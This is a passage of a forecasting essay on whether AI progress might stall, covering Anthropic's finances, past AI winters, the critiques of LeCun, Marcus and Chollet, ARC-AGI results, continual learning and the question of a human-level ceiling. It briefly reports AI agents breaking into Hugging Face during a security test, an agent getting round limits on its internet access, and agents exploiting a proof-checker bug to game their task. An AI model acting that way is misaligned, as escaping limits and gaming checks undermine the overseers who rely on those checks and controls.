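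Whether investors will keep paying depends on revenue. Anthropic's is unusually easy to examine because the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives its revenue to the end of September as $33.24 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion, but this is a poor measure of its business. According to an article quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half of the year was an accounting adjustment that reflected the company's rising value.

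Its operating results, which leave out that adjustment, are close to break-even. It made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, largely because it bought $5 billion of computing power on expensive short-term contracts. Computing and infrastructure cost about $10 billion that quarter, or 59% of revenue.

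Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion through 2045, nearly all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue growth is also slowing. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of 145%. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up 47%. Growing 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. But some of the revenue comes from developers who use Claude's answers to train competing models, which Anthropic is trying to prevent, and the filing doesn't show how much.

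A panel of 12 experts was recently more sceptical about the industry as a whole in the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. "AI is not yet paying its way," they write in a passage quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. They found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or in companies' returns, although investment has surpassed earlier booms. Anthropic's near break-even is consistent with their findings, because Anthropic relies on other companies for much of its computing power and a large part of the investment is therefore in those companies' accounts.

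The panel also says that scaling is running into limits on data and computing. It expects a change of method rather than a stall, although Constantin's headline describes scaling as "running out of road". *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the findings, including that progress is moving towards reasoning and using more computing when answering. The last finding is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

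Many people in the industry expect a financial correction. At a November conference, 80% of those who answered a poll thought AI was in a bubble that would probably deflate next year or later, according to Newcomer, a technology newsletter. Nearly all of them were also optimistic about Anthropic's share sale. Borrowing has also become more expensive. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2026 for the first time since 2023, and long-term government bond yields reached their highest level since 2002.

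### Could there be another AI winter?

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI collapses after it fails to meet expectations. The British mathematician James Lighthill helped cause the first one with a 1973 report for the government's Science Research Council. He argued that programs that worked on small puzzles would fail on real problems because the number of possibilities grows too fast. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 100 billion billion possible 20-step plans. Britain then ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut its AI funding, including money for a large project on understanding speech.

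Interest in AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from specialists. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one of them, XCON, to check orders, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI. But expert systems made foolish mistakes outside their narrow subjects, and keeping thousands of rules up to date was expensive. In 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran many expert systems collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Many AI companies failed within a few years.

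*But won't we run out of data* claims that this pattern is over. It argues that the earlier winters came when public funders lost patience, whereas private money now supports AI and ChatGPT is "printing money hand over fist". That explanation fits the 1970s much better than the 1980s, when private customers and investors paid for much of the boom and then abandoned it. The ChatGPT example is also doubtful. The essay cites OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, but press reports put the company's loss that year at about $5 billion.

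Real demand doesn't always protect investors either. Internet traffic grew rapidly throughout the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, yet companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could sell. After the crash, investment in networks fell sharply and several large firms went bankrupt. Nicholas Mersch, an investment analyst quoted by Investing News Network, argues that the AI boom is different because customers are already using the new capacity. That makes a complete collapse less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that customers will use everything companies have promised to build by 2030.

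Private revenue therefore makes a winter less likely and probably milder, but it doesn't rule one out. A company with $17 billion of revenue a quarter could keep a large research staff even if investors stopped lending to it. Research also continued through the earlier winters. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues built convolutional networks that read millions of bank cheques, and AlexNet later used the same basic design. A crash in the late 2020s would leave behind far better computers, much as the telecoms crash left cheap fibre for later companies.

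### Stopping by choice

Companies and voters can also limit AI even when chips and money are available. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In September it announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools, because an agent had got round limits on its internet access. It also reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

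These pauses delayed particular training runs and one product. OpenAI had a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, so the pauses had not stopped OpenAI's progress for long. At 14 index points a year, even a complete halt of one month would reduce progress by only about one point.

Shares in AI and chip companies fell around the world after Dario Amodei called in September for slower AI development, but chip shares recovered within about a week. The call didn't bind anyone. Anthropic's own contracts for computing power run for almost two decades, which suggests that it expects to keep growing whatever pace the industry agrees on.

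Opposition to data centres has had more tangible results. In November 2026 American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. AllMind's *Stanford's big AI report*, an automated summary of the AI Index, says resistance had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects over two years. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, published the same total in 2025, with $46 billion delayed and only $18 billion blocked. The total is about 7% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, and a company that loses one site can often build at another. Local opposition could matter more if it spread to most of the places with spare electricity.

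A lasting halt would probably need an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. Such an agreement would be easier to enforce than most bans on technology, because very few factories can make the chips, and data centres that use gigawatts of electricity are hard to hide. Chips already in use would be harder to control, as would better methods for training a dangerous model with fewer chips.

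## Do language models lack something that more training cannot supply?

More data, chips and money won't lead to superintelligence if language models lack an ability that training can't give them. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet have each said what they think is missing, and others point out that a model learns nothing lasting from its work. Their forecasts have a mixed record, but their arguments could still be right even where they got the dates wrong.

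### A model of the physical world

LeCun thinks a language model can't learn how physical objects behave, because text leaves out too much. He doesn't think training a model to predict video pixel by pixel would work either. If a camera turns towards a part of a room it hasn't filmed yet, nobody can predict the pattern of the carpet there, so a network that has to predict every pixel will produce a blurred average of possible carpets.

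Yann LeCun's alternative to language models, proposed in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network uses that summary to predict the summary of another part. Training compares the predicted summary with the real one, so the encoder can leave out details such as the texture of a carpet and keep the position and speed of a ball. If the encoder gave every video the same summary, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so designers have to add something that keeps the summaries varied. To choose an action, the system predicts the summary that would follow from each option and picks the option whose summary is closest to its goal.

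In 2025 Meta trained a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then control an arm in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This result is promising for robotics, but it doesn't show whether a language model could learn the same things in another way.

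Two experiments with small transformers bear more directly on this question. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained one on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5, D6, C3". It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The researchers could read what was on each square from the model's internal numbers with about 98% accuracy. When they changed those numbers to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi directions in New York. Its directions were nearly always valid, but the map they implied contained impossible streets. When the researchers simulated closing 1% of the streets, the model's accuracy fell to 67%.

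Predicting sequences can therefore produce a working model of a small world, contrary to LeCun's strongest claim, but it can also produce something that fails when conditions change. Leading models now train on images as well as text, so they have more to learn from than the systems he first criticised.

### Do mistakes pile up?

LeCun also argues that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in a long answer. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then

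chance of n tokens without a mistake = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Suppose a model goes off course at 1% of steps but, once off course, has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and recovering. Its chance of being on course levels off at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 95%, however long the job is. Reasoning models do learn to catch some of their own mistakes.

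Some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one mistake in 100 is like that, the original formula applies with e at 0.01%. The chance of avoiding a permanent mistake is then 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. LeCun's argument still holds in this weaker form, as a limit on jobs where neither people nor programs can find mistakes in time.

In formal mathematics, a computer can find every mistake in a proof. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Without this checking, if each line had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the chance that the original proof was sound would have been about 1 in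 36 million.

### Rules that hold for anything

Marcus's main objection is that neural networks generalise well between their training examples but unreliably beyond them. In the 1990s he described a network trained to copy binary numbers such as 0110 and 1010, all of which ended in 0. Given 1111, the network answered 1110, because the weights for the last digit had been trained only to produce a 0. A person would see the rule "copy the input", which works for any number. Ordinary programs express such rules with variables, symbols that can stand for anything, and Marcus wants AI to have them built in.

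Transformers can learn something close to a variable. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of these networks that find the last place the current token appeared and predict the token that followed it. This works even for random sequences the network has never seen, so the copying doesn't depend on the particular tokens. But a network may not learn a general rule for every task, as GPT-3's trouble with longer sums showed.

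In 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models could solve small stacks but almost always failed with ten or more discs, even when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle. Marcus saw this as strong support for his view. Critics replied that 15 discs take 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out. That doesn't explain the failure at ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves. But a model that got 99.9% of moves right would complete all 1,023 without a mistake only 36% of the time.

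When critics asked the models for a program to solve the puzzle, rather than a list of moves, the models wrote a correct one. Marcus can reasonably point out that a program is made of symbols, though his opponents can reply that a neural network with no built-in symbols wrote it.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better test of whether AI needs built-in symbols. DeepMind's 2024 entry relied on formal languages and symbolic software, and narrowly missed gold. The systems that reached gold standard a year later reasoned in ordinary language. AI evidently didn't need built-in symbols to reason at that level, though symbols remain very useful for checking answers.

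### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. By this definition, a person who plays chess decently after ten games has shown more intelligence than a program that plays well after ten million, even though the program is more skilled. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles to measure this ability, now called ARC-AGI-1.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each starting grid has a red line along one edge and some scattered blue squares, and in the finished grid the squares have slid over to the line. The line is at the bottom, left and top in the example pairs and on the right in the test. Most people quickly see that the squares move towards the line, but a solver that had learned only to move them down, left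 or up could not solve the test.

GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI puzzles and GPT-4o solved 5%, although programs that tried many combinations of operations could solve up to half. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet attributes the low scores to how language models work, which he summarizes as "memorize, fetch, apply". On this account, a model stores millions of small procedures from its training text and retrieves the one that fits the prompt. A new puzzle requires a combination of procedures that wasn't in the training text, so the model can't retrieve it.

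*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), dated 5 December, described the ARC test as still unbeaten after five years. About two weeks later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later estimated the cost at $26 a puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher, while paying a person to solve a puzzle costs about $5. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

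Chollet called o3 a breakthrough and concluded that "architecture is everything". He guessed that o3 searched through many chains of thought while another model judged them, and thought it depended on reasoning examples written by human experts. But the RL method that DeepSeek published a month later worked on an ordinary language model without such examples. Chollet was right that larger versions of GPT-4 were not enough, but the necessary change was smaller than he thought.

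ARC Prize has since released two harder versions.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7–87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Public reasoning models | Under 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | 0.26% |
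| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7–99.9% |

ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format. ARC Prize (2025) reported that when it came out, at least two people had solved each puzzle, while language models without reasoning scored zero. Semafor reported that by April 2026, leading models passed the existing tests easily. Chollet said then that a rapid rise in scores on the new third version would be real progress towards AGI.

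### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In an example from the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI that takes 100 actions on a level that takes people 10 scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. An AI that took 20 actions would get 25%. People have solved every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

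ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, each from a different harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats every company's model the same way and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a harness that keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material when the record gets too long.

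In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. ARC Prize replied that uniform settings keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder.

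The higher score is better for comparing Astra with people, because human players also kept their thoughts between moves. The lower score is better for comparing companies, and on that measure Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But its headline overstates the harness's role, because similar settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3%. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported a perfect score for the next Astra, only 0.1 percentage points above the earlier result.

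With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won. This comparison counts only experience inside the game, but Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience, and Astra's training gave it vastly more than any person has. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

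Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The first ARC test lasted five years and the third about six months. ARC Prize is now considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, neither of which is easy for ordinary people. This may mean that simple tasks on which people beat AI are running out, at least those done on a screen.

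### Learning on the job

Astra can learn a game while it plays, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Whatever a user explains goes into the context, the text the model reads before it replies, and a new conversation starts with an empty context.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that in June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called models' inability to keep learning from experience a "huge huge problem". He argued that employees become valuable by learning from their mistakes, and compared working with an AI to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first wrong note and writing instructions for the next student. Ilya Sutskever, who later agreed with Patel, compares today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. In his comparison, another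 student with real talent does well after 100 hours and has a better career.

Continuing to train the model on its work, the obvious remedy, can erase older skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that computes output = w × input and has learned to turn 2 into 6 has w = 3. If it then trains only on turning 1 into 5, w moves to 5 and the network turns 2 into 10. Adding a second parameter to the result would let the network fit both examples, since 1 × input + 4 gives 6 and 5, but it would probably find that solution only if it kept training on the old example too.

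Andrew Lampinen, who studies learning in people and machines, thinks forgetting is no longer the main difficulty in continual learning. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he points out that companies already train language models in several very different stages, and this would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the last. Larger networks also forget less. He thinks the weakest point is cumulative learning, in which each new skill makes the next easier to learn, as it does for a mathematician who already knows hundreds of concepts.

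Existing tools fix part of the problem. A model can write notes for its next session or look up old documents. This works well for facts, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and the context can hold only so many notes. Developers can also use distillation, which trains the model to answer without its notes the way it would with them. But frequent retraining is expensive, especially if every customer needs a different version. Lampinen thinks combining these tools might be enough, or that AI might need a design that separates short-term and long-term learning less sharply.

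Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks of sleep as the time when people turn the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain, and says that language models have no equivalent. In October 2025 he expected this and other weaknesses to take about a decade to fix.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more critical of language models. He argues that they learn mainly from what people wrote, when they should learn from the results of their own actions. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence and that forgetting is "totally curable". He has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

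In one experiment behind this plan, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 2,000 pairs of ImageNet categories, one pair after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the last, because it had gradually lost its ability to learn. They largely prevented this by continually resetting a few of the least useful neurons to random values. The networks were tiny by today's standards. Losing the ability to learn is also a different problem from forgetting old skills.

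Dario Amodei is more hopeful, and said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence for his view. Companies also release new models every few months, so all users benefit from newer training data, but the new models don't retain what a particular office recently taught its AI. Lampinen adds that AI doesn't need continual learning for every goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a model does, but the model can still discover something new in it.

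### Lambert's forecast

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the lack of continual learning would not hold back the kind of progress AI is making. He still doubts that this progress leads to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train and run large models. A computer can measure the cost of an answer or the speed of a chip, so AI agents can try thousands of changes and keep those that help. He also expects AI to find connections between scientific fields whose researchers rarely talk to each other.

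Lambert thinks this will make AI much cheaper and experiments much easier, but won't make models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks AI might not gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. METR's finding that models design poor tests of AI fits this view, as does Mowshowitz's remark in *AI #196* that models are still remarkably bad at writing. ARC-AGI-3 fits it less well, since learning the rules of an unfamiliar game is neither mathematics nor coding. But a computer can score the games, so that result doesn't show what AI can learn where success is hard to measure.

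Lambert also expects good ideas to become more valuable as engineering gets easier, which weakens his forecast. If researchers can test ideas much faster, they are more likely to find one that changes the nature of the models. He may still be right for the next few years, but his argument gives little reason to think the limit is permanent.

### How long does it take to find a missing idea?

People who expect progress to continue often reply that if AI needs a new idea, someone will find it. Between 2012 and 2024, the field needed about five major new ideas to reach today's language models and image generators.

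| Idea | First shown | Widely known success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014 | Google Translate, 2016 | 2 |
| Diffusion | 2015 | DALL-E 2, 2022 | 7 |
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 |
| Training on human preferences | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| Chains of thought | 2022 | o1, 2024 | 2 |

That is a new idea every two or three years, each of which took two to seven years to become a widely known success. Others might choose a slightly different list. More importantly, these times are counted from when somebody had the idea, and they would be much longer if counted from when researchers first noticed the problem. Sepp Hochreiter explained in 1991 why recurrent networks struggle to connect distant parts of a sequence, 23 years before attention was introduced. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and researchers are still working on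 it.

The length of the delay therefore depends on whether the missing idea already exists in rough form. A rough version may exist for learning on the job, because researchers can build on notes, distillation and Sutton's resets. If one of these is enough, the wait may be several years, judging by the table. We can't use the table to estimate the wait if AI needs an idea nobody has thought of.

Current methods could keep improving AI at mathematics, programming and many other tasks while researchers look for a way to make it learn on the job, so even a long search wouldn't necessarily stall progress. General capability would level off only if those gains ran out before somebody found that way of learning.

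## Is there a ceiling near human ability?

Even an AI that kept learning on the job might level off once it had learned everything people could teach it. Such a ceiling would limit every method, not only those that lack a key idea.

### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and a student who only copies a teacher seldom becomes much better than the teacher. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, calls his version of this argument the abstraction barrier. He thinks AI can recombine concepts that people have already put into words, but may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to work out general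 relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

A person who had read only those books wouldn't discover general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries of further observation and experiment to discover it. So the example may show only that AI has to do experiments, not that it can't form concepts.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher to copy, but someone or something has to judge the answers. Suppose a grader gives 1 to answers that seem right and 0 to the rest, and judges correctly with probability q. A right answer earns q on average and a wrong one earns 1 − q, so the advantage of being right is

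q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

With a grader who is correct 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.8. When questions are so hard that the grader can only guess, the advantage is zero, and training can't teach the model to prefer right answers. If persuasive wrong answers usually fool the grader, the advantage is negative and training makes the model worse. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty of judging superhuman work the "evaluation problem".

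Greater intelligence might also achieve little. In the Korea Times article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compares AI companies' hopes with the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

Some outcomes are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. Better reasoning can't replace the missing measurements. This limits both people and machines, and there is no reason it should stop machines at the human level.

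### Reasons to doubt it

Physics allows better thinking machines than the human brain. The brain has to fit in a skull, and its fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, while signals in optical fibre travel over a million times faster. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any machine, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information, but none of these sets a ceiling at the human level.

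Theory doesn't put a ceiling near human ability either. Marcus Hutter, another of the DeepMind researchers, has described an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could run, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can earn a higher average reward across all such possible worlds, using the same weights. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation, but programs can approximate it more closely as they get more computing power. The simplest approximations need so much extra computing for each improvement that they are useless in practice, so the theory shows that agents could surpass people but not how to build them.

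An owner can also copy an AI together with everything it has learned, whereas a human expert takes decades to train. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, a company that can run 1,000 copies of a human-level researcher will be able to run a million three years later. It is less clear how much more a million near-identical researchers would discover, since human teams benefit from members who know different things.

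Finally, a reward that a computer can check lets a system surpass its teachers, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

### Predicting many authors

Even imitating human writing can require more ability than the writers had, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer could have picked two prime numbers and multiplied them in seconds. A model that has read only "8,633 =" must find the factors, which takes longer. If the primes had hundreds of digits, no known method could find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Similarly, scientists copy the result of their experiment into a paper, but a perfect predictor would have to work it out from the description of the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about language models in 2023.

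A model must also predict experts in thousands of subjects, and no single author knows them all. Where authors share a subject, their mistakes can cancel out. If chess players choose the best move 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of 25 players will choose it about 85% of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found such an effect in 2024. Their transformer, trained on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, played at about 1,500 when it always favoured its most likely moves. But voting removes only the mistakes that players don't share, and a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them.

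Training on prediction therefore rewards superhuman skill but does not guarantee it. The ability to factor large numbers, for example, would reduce a model's average prediction error so little that training might never produce it. A model may also have a skill and not show it, because imitating a weak player accurately means making the mistakes that player would make.

### How long did machines take to pass people?

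If AI tended to stop near the human level, programs should have slowed down as they approached the best humans. AI Impacts, a research group that has measured the pace of AI progress in several tasks, found that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beyond the world champion (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). A beginner has a rating of around 800 and the human record is 2,882, so programs gained about 42 points a year on average.

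| Task | Range crossed | Years taken | Further years of progress, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 | About 11 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 | 3 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 | – |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 | 5 |

Programs kept improving after they passed people in chess, Go and image recognition, so none of these cases suggests that progress pauses at the human level. But they suggest that AI can take decades to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best. An AI that matched the median person at most tasks might still take a long time to match the best people at all of them, although today's companies spend far more on computing than the chess programmers did.

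ImageNet is a better test of the argument about human graders than chess or Go, because people supplied its labels, whereas a computer can identify the winner of a game. Andrej Karpathy practised on the contest's photographs and got his error down to about 5%, and the network that won in 2015 beat him. A network could surpass a person because labelling was easier than the contest. The people who built ImageNet showed workers a picture with one word, asked whether they matched, and combined several votes. A contestant had to choose among 1,000 categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog. Where people can judge an answer more easily than they can produce it, their judgement can train a system that beats them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took only three years to cross the range of human performance, after more than 14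 years of work to reach the bottom of it.

### From FrontierMath to unsolved problems

Mathematics is now the best test of whether AI can surpass the most skilled people. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

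The errors explain little of this rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would have meant only about 9% on the rest. But showing that AI has gone beyond all the problem writers combined requires a problem nobody has solved. Even a perfect score on this test can't show that, because the writers knew the answers.

The Navier–Stokes problem was one. Its equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an unreleased model had found such a breakdown. In its solution, a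 smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms and becomes narrower and faster without limit, while its energy stays finite.

The successful group had about 10,000 copies of the model working at once. They found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents, and Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. Work on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, tried different versions of it on different groups and passed useful ideas between the groups. Mathematicians were also close to an answer. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, recalls that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. The AI worked faster than people, but mathematicians might have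 solved the problem within a few years anyway.

### Is the Navier–Stokes proof correct?

As of December 2026, OpenAI's proof is probably correct but not officially accepted. NPR reported in September that mathematicians believed it was technically sound but had learned little from the dense 166-page paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize money. The Clay Institute won't consider awarding a prize until a solution has been published, survived at least two years of scrutiny and won broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize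 math problem*.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not released by 25 November.

The evidence for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement it contains, so someone has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers used two independent programs to compare Alpöge's theorem with one that experts had already vetted. They also ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, so the checkers are unlikely to all share a bug.

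These results are strong evidence against a ceiling in mathematics, since generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because Alpöge chose the overall approach, although he says that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. In October OpenAI also claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, with a proof that builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. Five outside physicists accepted the proof without claiming to understand it fully. Edward Witten, a leading figure in the field, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He guesses that the other half, where AI has no plan like Balaban's to follow,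 is "pretty far off".

If he is right, AI did an enormous amount of skilled work on a human idea. That is enough to go beyond what people have achieved, but it doesn't show that AI can invent concepts as important as calculus.

### Fields without a quick check

Medicine has no fast, automatic check like the one Lean provides for mathematical proofs. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to design and eight to test. An AI that designed drugs instantly would shorten the process by only 20%. Mukunda makes a similar point about cancer research, where experiments on living patients take years.

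Slow experiments limit how fast AI can progress in medicine, but they don't keep it at the human level. Better drug design can make each trial more useful. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. AI can also learn from old experiments without waiting for new ones, as AlphaFold did with protein shapes that biologists had already found.

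Work such as writing a novel or deciding what a company should do is hard to score, because people disagree about what is good or find out only years later. Models may have designed such poor tests for METR partly because nobody can score thousands of designs quickly enough to train on them.

Even an automatic check can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly among the agents, though some reported it and organised a boycott. A more capable system is better at finding such bugs, so its tests have to improve along with it.

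### Routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence that could operate together: more computing power and data, new methods, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. They also list seven things that could slow progress and what might reduce each one.

| Friction | What might reduce it |
|---|---|
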